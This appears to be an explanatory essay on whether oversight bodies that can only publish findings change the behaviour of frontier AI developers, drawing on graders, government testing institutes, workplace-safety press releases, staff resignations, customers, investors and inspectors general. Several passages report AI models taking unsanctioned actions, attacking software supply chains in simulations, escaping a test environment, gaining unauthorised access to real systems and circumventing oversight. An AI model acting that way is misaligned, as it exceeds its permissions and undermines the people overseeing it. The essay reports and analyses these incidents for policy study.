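# Whether oversight bodies that can only publish can change what frontier AI developers do

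## What a publicity-only body is, and the argument for it

A publicity-only body is an oversight body that can observe what an organisation does, judge it and publish the judgement, but cannot itself impose sanctions, meaning penalties or prohibitions such as a fine, a ban or the loss of a licence. Examples include the inspectors general who audit American government departments, the human rights rapporteurs of the United Nations, the member states of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) when they review one another's policies, and the compilers of hospital and corporate rankings.

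Most of the outside bodies that monitor frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are publicity-only bodies. They rely heavily on two kinds of document that the developers write and publish themselves. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

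Whether publicity alone can change what frontier AI developers do is largely an empirical question. Most of the good evidence comes from fields that have used public naming and ranking for longer, such as workplace safety, hospitals and anti-bribery law.

### Where the boundary lies

A body is publicity-only if all it can do with its findings is publish them, even if it has a legal right to demand files. A workable test is whether the organisation it criticises could continue the same conduct indefinitely and face no losses except those that other people choose to impose.

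A company cannot ignore a regulator's findings without risk, since the regulator can fine it or shut it down. An auditor whose certificate the law requires is a less obvious case. The auditor of a listed company cannot fine anyone, but the company needs a signed opinion to file lawful accounts, so a refusal to sign has legal consequences even if no investor reads it.

Whistleblowers, journalists and campaign groups also cannot impose sanctions, but they differ from a publicity-only body in lacking a standing task and a common yardstick. A whistleblower usually makes a single disclosure of what they happened to see. A journalist follows the news and has no duty to return to a subject, though a newspaper that ranks every hospital each year by a published method is doing the work of an oversight body. A campaign group starts from the outcome it wants. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety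 Index* (2026) resembles campaigning in some respects. The institute campaigns for limits on AI development, and one of the index's 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is a scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. But seven outside experts assign the grades, they apply the same scales to all nine companies, and the institute repeats the exercise twice a year. The institute therefore counts as a publicity-only body, though one with a known point of view.

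A regulator that issues a press release about a firm it has fined, as American workplace-safety inspectors have done, is not a publicity-only body. The release can still provide evidence about the effect of publicity if it changes the behaviour of other firms that were not fined. But this is weaker evidence about publicity alone, because firms that read the release also learn that an inspector could visit and fine them.

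In a peer review, members of a group examine one another and end with a report and recommendations. Some peer reviews, such as the OECD's reviews of anti-bribery law, include the power to order a repeat examination. A review with this power is still publicity-only, because a repeat examination takes up officials' time and embarrasses them but takes no money from the government and doesn't forbid it from carrying on as before.

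Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is a publicity-only body when it makes recommendations on general policy, but not when it rules on individual posts. According to the board's *How we do our work*, its decision on a single post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law, so the board can block an action. Its policy recommendations do not bind Meta, though the company has undertaken to answer each one publicly within 30 days. Meta also funds the board, and added $150 million to its trust in July 2022. This is relevant to how far outsiders trust the board but does not change its powers.

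### Who watches the frontier developers

The monitors fall into four rough groups: graders, evaluators to whom companies give access, trackers of promises, and government testing institutes without penal powers. The main ones in late 2026 are these:

- The Future of Life Institute publishes letter grades for nine developers in six areas.
- SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates and ranks the developers' published safety frameworks as exercises in risk management.
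- AI Lab Watch and AISafetyClaims.org, both projects of Zach Stein-Perlman, assess how developers work to avert catastrophic risks; as of July 2026 neither had an update later than September 2025.
- Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose.
- The OECD compared, in a September 2025 report, what companies had disclosed through the G7's voluntary reporting scheme.
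- METR, a nonprofit that lives on donations, evaluates models using access that the developers supply, and reviews developers' own risk reports.
- Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024.
- The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, on £66 million a year.
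- The US Commerce Department's testing centre, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests models under voluntary agreements.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, fits the definition by design. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives it no regulatory role and no responsibility for release decisions. It does publish findings, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

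The American centre no longer meets the definition because it tests models without publishing its research. It signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By November it had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials described a request that it report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A body that tests models but does not publish may still influence developers in private, but the argument for publicity does not apply to it.

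### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting results from a publicity-only body can be put as a chain:

1. The body can see the conduct that matters.
2. People believe its finding and can compare it with findings about others.
3. An audience with leverage hears the finding. These are people who can make the target pay for it, such as staff, customers, investors or legislators.
4. The cost that this audience threatens exceeds the cost of changing.
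5. The target changes its conduct and not only its appearance, and the change lasts.

Kinzelbach and Lehmann's *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?*, a review of research on public criticism of repressive governments, describes the same mechanism, in which criticism works by making abuses more damaging to the offender and needs an audience to do so. The argument requires all five premises to hold. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five would hold only about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In practice the premises are linked, since a body that sees more is probably also easier to believe.

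The AI monitors differ a great deal on the first premise. Most graders work from documents. Wang and colleagues turned eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only where a company's own public material showed that it had kept the commitment. The average score was 53% overall but 17% on protecting model weights, the numerical parameters someone would need to steal to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on weight protection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of those companies may guard their weights well without saying so publicly. The Future of Life Institute similarly concedes that it cannot independently verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

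A body that runs models itself can observe behaviour first-hand that an outsider could only read about in a system card. In July 2026 the British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter. The institute's access to models depends on goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it until American agencies had reviewed them. Access was restored after 17 days.

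The second premise combines belief and comparison, which can conflict. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on one scale, so a reader can quickly see who is behind, but the grades rest on the discretion of a small panel with no fixed weights for the indicators. METR studies fewer companies in much more depth. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research, and four developers took part in a study of AI agents working inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Such findings carry more authority on their subject, but a customer cannot use them to rank a developer that did not take part. METR's dependence on the companies for access also gives some readers a reason to doubt it, which is presumably why it publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and, in the risk report, a statement on what the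 companies had redacted.

Publishing a finding does not ensure that it reaches anyone who can act on it. Kinzelbach and Lehmann found that the success of criticism of a government depends largely on the health of the domestic opposition, which is in a position to use it. At least some legislators want findings about AI. In June 2026 the office of US Senator Ted Budd published *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, a request for findings that CAISI had stopped publishing.

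The fourth premise is that a target that cares only about money changes when *pL* is greater than *C*, where *L* is the loss an audience could inflict, *p* is the probability the target assigns to the audience inflicting it, and *C* is the cost of complying. If a developer sees a 5% chance of losing a $100 million contract, its expected loss is $5 million. That is many times the cost of a fuller system card, but far less than the cost of delaying a release and losing $50 million in sales to a competitor. Publicity should therefore win cheap changes much more readily than expensive ones, and in this industry the cheap changes are mostly changes to documents.

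The fifth premise therefore deserves suspicion even where the other four look sound. A developer can make a cosmetic change, altering a document or the measured indicator but not the underlying conduct. It can also substitute, improving what the monitors watch while neglecting the rest. And it can reverse a change. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if they neared a danger line.

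A rival account does not depend on the arithmetic. Some of the scholars whom Kinzelbach and Lehmann review hold that a government may comply because it has accepted the norm or wants to be regarded as a respectable peer. In the best-known model, by Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, a criticised government first denies the criticism, then makes tactical concessions it does not mean, and under sustained pressure may come to believe in the rule. Something like this could happen in a company whose engineers already worry about safety, and the argument could then hold even if the fourth premise were false. But in the model, change still begins with pressure and passes through a long period of insincere concessions, which an outsider could easily mistake for success.

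### Why a change after criticism proves little by itself

Suppose a body criticises a company in March and the company has changed its conduct by September. The criticism may have caused the change, but the company may also have planned it in January, or a new law may have forced it. An improvement may also be luck. Critics tend to pick targets at their worst, and an unusually bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A hospital that a newspaper names after a chance run of deaths will probably look better the next year even if nobody does anything.

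Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, after publishing a more detailed safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks in that period, and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, notes that American and European legal deadlines were approaching. The grades do not show how much the index and the deadlines each contributed to these changes. Wang and colleagues encounter the same problem with pledges, and want companies to report in a way that would show whether a pledge led them to do anything they would not otherwise have done.

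What the company would have done otherwise is something no one can observe. Researchers have three main ways to estimate it.

The simplest way to estimate the effect of publication is to compare the targets that the body named with similar ones that it did not. If infections fall from 10 to 7 per thousand patients in the hospitals that a ranking covers, and from 9 to 7 in hospitals that it leaves out, the estimated effect of the ranking is a reduction of 1 infection per thousand, the difference between the two falls. The estimate is right only if infection rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ranking. It is too low if the ranking also scares the uncovered hospitals into improving.

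A cutoff rule gives a cleaner comparison. If inspectors publicly label every school that scores below 40 out of 100 as failing, schools scoring 39 and 40 are nearly alike except for the label. A jump in later performance exactly at the cutoff is hard to explain by anything other than the label, provided that schools cannot manipulate their scores to cross the cutoff and that no other consequence starts at the same score. The result applies to schools near the cutoff and may not hold for the worst ones.

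Random assignment is the strongest design for testing whether publicity changes behavior. A lottery decides which targets the body names, or whose results it publishes. With enough targets, the publicized and unpublicized groups will be alike on average in every respect, including those nobody measured. Oversight bodies seldom agree to this because it means keeping quiet about some of the offenders they have found.

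None of the three transfers easily to frontier developers. The graders cover nearly every company of interest, which leaves almost no ungraded companies for comparison. A lottery that named four of nine developers would have only 126 possible outcomes, so only a large and very uniform effect would stand out from chance, and the other five developers would see the publicity too. For AI, the evidence is mostly circumstantial: dates, the wording of revised documents, and the reasons that companies give. Some of it can still be good. If a developer rewrites the exact clause a critic quoted within days of the criticism, when no law required the change and no rival did the same, that is better evidence that criticism worked than any rise in an average grade.

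## Who can make bad publicity costly

The condition *pL* > *C* treats everyone who might react to a finding as one audience with one probability of acting. A developer in fact faces several audiences, which differ both in how likely they are to act and in how much they could cost it. A fuller rule keeps them apart. The target changes its conduct if

*s* × Σ(*r* × *L*) > *C*

where *s* is the chance that the body publishes the finding and people believe it, and *r* is the chance that a given audience then acts. *C* is still the cost of changing, but each audience now has its own *L*. The Σ means adding up *r* × *L* over all the audiences.

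### A worked example

Suppose a developer's managers think there is an 80% chance that a critical finding will come out and convince people, so *s* = 0.8. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Audience | Chance that it acts (*r*) | Loss if it does (*L*) | Expected loss (*r* × *L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.02 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Staff | 0.05 | $400 million | $20 million |
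| Investors | 0.01 | $5 billion | $50 million |

The expected losses total $90 million, and multiplying by 0.8 gives $72 million. That easily justifies publishing a document that costs $1 million to prepare, but not a release delay that costs $200 million.

Better reporting alone would not make the delay worthwhile. Even if *s* rose to 1, the threat would be only $90 million, and the sum over the audiences would have to reach $250 million. Staff would have to be 45% likely to act instead of 5%, or investors 4.2% likely instead of 1%. In this example, a monitor that wants an expensive change would gain more by finding an audience that cares than by writing a more rigorous report.

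A cheap concession can also reduce the pressure on a developer to do more. If the $1 million document satisfies most of the people who were upset, the threat might fall from $72 million to $15 million, making the delay even harder to justify.

The rule is crude. Losses can overlap: if a share price falls because customers are leaving, that loss should count only once. Managers act on their own estimates of *r* and *L*, which may be too high or too low. *C* is a net figure, so if a delay spares the company an accident, the money saved is subtracted from the lost sales. The example also leaves out legislators and regulators, who can respond to a finding with a law or a fine.

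Even so, the rule leads to a testable prediction that publicity can get developers to publish a document or reword a policy, but not to delay a release or spend heavily on security. A fair test requires estimating how much of a burden a change would be before looking at what the company did. Otherwise, anyone could defend the rule by claiming that whatever the company agreed to must have been a small burden.

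The invented $200 million is, if anything, a low estimate of what a delay would cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the registration document the company filed before selling shares to the public, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $180 million a day. A late release would put only part of this at risk each day, but could do so for weeks.

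### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Some of the best measurements of how bad publicity affects companies come from American workplace safety. Each year, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of the eight million workplaces they cover. In May 2009, OSHA's head office told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from one inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and the trade press. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to measure how the releases affected other employers.

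In April 2009, for example, OSHA issued a release about a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, in a region that already had such a cutoff. The agency had fined the plant $73,275 for faults that included missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

The cutoff seems to give a fair comparison. OSHA did not announce it publicly, so employers had no obvious way to aim below it. In an earlier draft of the study, Johnson (2017) found no suspicious bunching of fines on either side.

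But the regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points, from about 7%. In later inspections of other facilities in the same sector within 5 kilometres, Johnson found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection around employers just above the cutoff than around those just below it. Since only about a quarter of the crossings led to an extra release, the estimated effect of one actual release is 0.40 / 0.24, or about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73% fall from the usual 2.3.

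Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. The 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the conversion is rough. The estimated 73% drop in violations is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, or from a fifth of the usual number to all of it.

Safety at the neighbouring facilities seems to have really improved. Their workers suffered fewer injuries. In the online appendix, Johnson reports that the most dangerous class of violation became rarer and that the improvement showed no clear sign of fading over three years. The neighbours also broke fewer of the rules that the named employer had not broken, so they did more than correct the faults they had read about.

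The effect appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson split the sample by the share of each county's inspected workplaces that had a union. In the more unionised half, a release cut violations at facilities within 10 kilometres by 1.77 per inspection, or about 75%. In the less unionised half, the estimated effect was almost zero. Johnson found the same contrast between states without and with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by banning compulsory union fees. The difference between the halves is only just statistically significant, and the injury figures are too noisy to confirm it. The pattern still supports Johnson's explanation that workers could use the bad news to make demands, and that employers cleaned up to avoid those demands.

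Business customers may have mattered as well. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA issued a press release about the manufacturer. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers said their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

OSHA's power to fine employers under clear legal rules probably explains part of the effect, though. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that a press release raised the number of whistleblower tips by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry. The tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries, and the effect was larger in counties with stronger protections for employees.

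The union result therefore has two possible explanations. Workers in strongly unionised places may have bargained harder, or they may have been more willing to call an inspector. Workers at an AI company can bargain after a bad grade, but the grader has no inspectors to send.

The evidence that publicity changed the behaviour of the named employers is weaker than the evidence that it changed their neighbours' behaviour. The named employers had fewer violations afterwards when Johnson counted every inspection, but the improvement shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero when he left out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident. This matters for AI because the graders name almost the whole industry, so there are few unnamed companies for the publicity to deter.

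Guardrails and wiring are also cheap, so Johnson's result is good evidence that publicity can get companies to make inexpensive changes, at least where a regulator backs the publicity. It has little bearing on whether publicity could make a company hold back its main product.

### Staff

Workers can cause trouble for their employer even if they have no union. In *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of his study, Johnson points to workers at Google and Starbucks who used social media to publicise their employers' bad practices. Many AI researchers worry about safety, and they are scarce and can move to a rival, so a developer has reason to avoid upsetting them.

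The clearest case of staff pressure working is from May 2024. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the provision embarrassed him and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week the company dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

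The decision rule easily accounts for this. Piper was describing a written clause, so OpenAI could hardly deny it. Current employees had reason to worry about their own equity. Dropping the clause cost OpenAI almost no money, though it lost a means of silencing critics. OpenAI acted quickly, and the change closely matched the criticism, which is fairly strong evidence that publicity caused it. The change was also real, because people who had been bound to silence could now speak. But the publicity came from a reporter with inside sources, and a grader who works from published documents would probably never have seen the clause.

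The concession did not stop safety staff from leaving. Fortune reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that by August 2024 nearly half of the OpenAI employees working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can) had left.

Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 raised much broader concerns than a contract term. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, writing that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that two colleagues still at the company publicly backed him. One, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic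 did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

The criticism had unusually strong confirmation from inside Anthropic, but the company had issued no corporate response when TNW published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The rule may explain this silence. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. Anthropic had no clause it could delete in response, and the obvious remedy was to slow down while its rivals carried on, which would be about as expensive as any change a developer could make.

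David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October. He argued in an Atlantic essay that the company's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

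That reply took little effort, but OpenAI was also making costly decisions. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported that the company had delayed a model release over safety concerns, and The News International reported that it was pausing training. If criticism caused these decisions, they are evidence against the prediction that publicity does not bring about costly changes. The reports appeared within two days of Robinson's essay, so the essay itself had little time to influence the decisions, though months of earlier criticism could have contributed. OpenAI also had a more direct reason to slow down, because its AI agents had repeatedly acted without authorisation. Robinson himself pointed to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI might well have delayed a release over that problem even if nobody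 outside the company had noticed it.

Coxon and Robinson were more a source of publicity than an audience for it. Safety staff probably learn little about their own employer from an outsider's grade, since they know things the grader cannot see. A published finding may still help them, because they can cite it in an internal argument without leaking anything. It may matter more to people considering a job offer, who know less about the company.

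Quitting also gives employees less leverage than a union would, because union members can make repeated demands while keeping their jobs. A Lawfare commentary on the 2024 departures from OpenAI argued that researchers who believed AI risk to be deadly serious were giving up perhaps their best opportunity to work on it. That sacrifice makes their concern believable, but each person can make it only once, and it leaves the company with one fewer internal critic.

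Staff have also acted together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment (Fortune, 2026). The letter asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, but it contained no threat against the employers. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

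But employees often have a financial interest in protecting their company from bad publicity. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Most of his former colleagues would lose money if a scandal lowered the share price and gain from a successful release. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes tension at the company between effective altruists, whose movement helped to create it, and people hoping to gain from the share sale. Staff who want to help outside monitors may also fear for their jobs. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny.

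### Customers

Customers could hurt a developer faster than staff could. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, but its customers can reduce their usage relatively quickly. Some of the computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. A boycott by a few large buyers would therefore cut revenue but leave much of the cost in place.

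It is harder to tell whether safety findings would prompt customers to leave. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors' models, and also mentions complaints about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. This is one commentator's interpretation, not a measurement of why customers left or stayed, but it is plausible. A company choosing a coding assistant can see at once whether the code works, but it can't tell from using the product whether the developer protects its model weights.

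Quarterly revenue is a poor way to detect a boycott. A better way to estimate *r* for customers would be to compare a developer's cancellations after a particular finding with those at a rival that the finding did not concern. That comparison could still mislead if the rival released a better model in the same month.

Easy switching raises *L*, because unhappy customers can leave, but it also raises *C*, because customers can leave a developer that delays a model to test it for longer. If buyers care more about capability than safety, easier switching could weaken the case for caution.

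In 2026 the US government, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for keeping safety limits on the use of its models. In February President Trump announced that he had told every federal agency to give up the company's technology (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic had refused to agree that the government could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

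In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that other customers might delay purchases, decide against buying or demand extra contractual protection. The company therefore takes the link between reputation and sales seriously, at least when describing risks to investors. It also went to court over its limits when dropping them might have kept a customer, a choice that would be hard to predict from financial incentives alone. The episode suggests that conviction, or concern about how staff and other buyers would see a retreat, can sometimes outweigh a large and certain loss.

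### Investors

Investors in Anthropic almost certainly know about the safety concerns. Mills counts about 70,000 words in the risk section of its filing, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's. Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models are getting better at circumventing oversight, and that four of them gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. It also warns that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

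These disclosures are weak evidence that investors are pushing Anthropic to be safer. A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to list anything that might go wrong, because shareholders can sue over risks it concealed. Describing a danger in a prospectus is also much easier than reducing it. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

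Investors have reasons to care about a disaster. Nolan quotes a warning in the filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interviewer remarked that hardly a week passed without news of a model going rogue, and asked an analyst what risk this posed to shareholders. But a bad grade from a nonprofit should matter to investors only if it changes their estimates of future accidents, sales or regulation.

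Anthropic's share sale offers a rough test of whether bad publicity deters investors. On 18 November 2026, a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The shares began trading the next day and closed 17% above the offer price, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

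Investors clearly did not pull out, but they had known the critics' main arguments for months, so the offer price may already have reflected them. Trading was also volatile enough to hide a modest effect from the criticism. Within a week the share price had fallen below the offer price, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026).

Shareholders who wanted a change at Anthropic would have trouble forcing one. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, so outside investors can complain or sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. Employees other than the co-founders receive a special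 class of shares that carries votes only on certain matters.

If investors sold their shares, it would hurt Anthropic less than usual in the short run because the company has so much cash, which Mowshowitz estimates at $131 billion even before the share sale. Selling could hurt more later, because investors may gain leverage if Anthropic has to raise money again. Mowshowitz estimates its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need still more computing. At Google and Meta, the value of the shares also depends on large advertising businesses, so a finding about AI safety would affect the share price less.

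The founders' control also protects them from shareholders who would object to an expensive safety measure. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its leaders therefore have more freedom than most to accept a large *C* voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, they are willing to host outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow the development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does the same.

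## A right to look or permission to look: inspectors general and UN rapporteurs

Evaluators who work inside a company can see unpublished information, but they can stay only as long as the company allows. Publicity-only bodies in government have faced this problem for decades. American inspectors general have a legal right to read the files of the departments they audit. UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who report on a human rights theme or a single country, can visit a country only if its government agrees.

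### The powers of an inspector general

In 1976, after investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, Congress gave the department an inspector general. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created 12 more for large departments and agencies. By July 2026 there were 70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). A Senate committee argued in 1978 that auditors have an inherent conflict of interest when they work for the person whose programmes they audit. Inspectors general therefore work within a department but hire their own staff, and they report to Congress as well as to the head of the department.

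Under the Act and its amendments, most inspectors general have these powers:

- They can read the department's own records directly, without a subpoena.
- They can subpoena documents from outsiders, such as contractors.
- They decide what to audit or investigate, and the head of the department cannot stop them except in some national security cases.
- They can take complaints from the department's employees, whose identity they must protect.
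- They report to Congress twice a year. The head of the department forwards the report and can attach comments, but cannot rewrite it.
- They can send the head of the department a "seven-day letter" about a particularly serious problem. He or she must pass it to Congress within seven days.

Direct access to records lets an inspector general check the figures that everyone else relies on. The inspector general for Veterans Affairs, for example, investigated whether staff at a medical centre in Salisbury, North Carolina, had manipulated waiting-time data to meet scheduling targets. An outsider grading hospitals on reported waiting times would have rewarded any manipulation.

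An inspector general's legal right to records has not always secured access to them. The original statute seemed to grant this access, but from 2010 the FBI withheld certain material, including grand jury testimony, from the Justice Department's inspector general. In 2015 the department's own lawyers largely sided with the FBI. Congress ended the dispute by passing a second statute, the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016, which strengthened access to records and made it easier to compare databases held by different agencies.

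Inspectors general can do more than publish. Their audits and inspections end in findings and recommendations, but an investigation of an individual can lead to prosecution, dismissal or a ban from government contracts, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Some offices can also make arrests. Their audits are closer than their investigations to what AI monitors do.

### How many recommendations lead to action

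Inspectors general judge their success mainly by the money they might save. For fiscal year 2023, the council that coordinates their work reported about $93 billion in potential savings, or roughly $26 for every dollar spent on their offices.

That figure is a poor measure of what publicity achieves. Much of it is auditors' estimates of what a department could save by following their advice, and agreeing to a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. The total also includes money recovered through criminal and civil cases, where the threat came from a court. A few very large estimates can make up most of a year's total. Above all, the figure has no comparison group, so it includes savings managers would have made anyway.

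The number of unfinished recommendations is also hard to interpret. In 2013, staff of the House oversight committee counted nearly 17,000 open recommendations from inspectors general, up from about 11,000 in 2009, and estimated that carrying them out could save $67 billion. The backlog could mean that departments were ignoring advice, that auditors were giving more of it, or that the remaining changes, such as replacing a computer system, took a long time.

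Even a completion rate depends heavily on how one counts. Suppose an inspector general makes 100 recommendations. The department carries out 50 in the first year and 25 more over the next three. Another 10 lapse because a programme ends, and 15 are still open after four years. The same record gives a rate of 50% after one year, 75% after four, or 85% after four if lapsed recommendations are counted as closed. An office could also raise its rate by recommending only what managers already planned to do.

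Under federal law, a department is expected to decide how to respond to an audit recommendation within six months and to finish acting on it within a year. Inspectors general list the overdue recommendations in their reports to Congress, which has clear leverage because it sets the department's budget. If departments still leave thousands of recommendations open, then even good access and a powerful audience, which AI monitors usually lack, do not guarantee that the target will change.

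### The dismissals of January 2025

The President can remove about half of all inspectors general, and agency heads can remove the rest. In most cases the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress, with a "substantive rationale". On the night of 24 January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed a group of inspectors general by email without giving that notice. The New York Times, as cited in the encyclopedia article *Inspector General Act of 1978*, counted at least 12 dismissals, and later counts were about 17.

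Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the plaintiffs. She reasoned that the President could give Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

The ruling showed how little the notice rule protects inspectors general. The rule entitles Congress to an explanation and some time to object, but the inspector general can still be removed. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the rule as covering 63 of the 70 inspector general posts. A few inspectors general have much stronger protection. The Postal Service's governors can remove its inspector general only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and only if at least seven of the nine governors agree in writing.

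The offices survived. When a post falls vacant, a deputy takes over automatically, and the President can replace the deputy only with someone who has recently worked in an inspector general's office. The acting official inherits the staff and the right to read the files. Whether the remaining inspectors general have become more cautious is much harder to measure. One could compare how often offices under acting and confirmed leaders criticise senior officials, but the offices that lost their leaders were not a random sample.

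The government can also cut off publication without dismissing anyone. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the inspectors general's council, and Oversight.gov, the website that collects their reports, went offline for a time. The inspectors general's own budgets have some protection because Congress sees the amount each one originally requested, along with any complaint that the President's figure would "substantially inhibit" the work. This protection again depends on Congress being willing to respond.

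### What rapporteurs can do without a right of entry

Special rapporteurs have far fewer resources. The UN Human Rights Council appoints them but does not pay them. Most have another job and rely on a small UN staff for help. They visit countries, write to governments about alleged abuses, and publish reports. Many governments have issued standing invitations to all rapporteurs, but a government can still delay a visit by not agreeing to a date.

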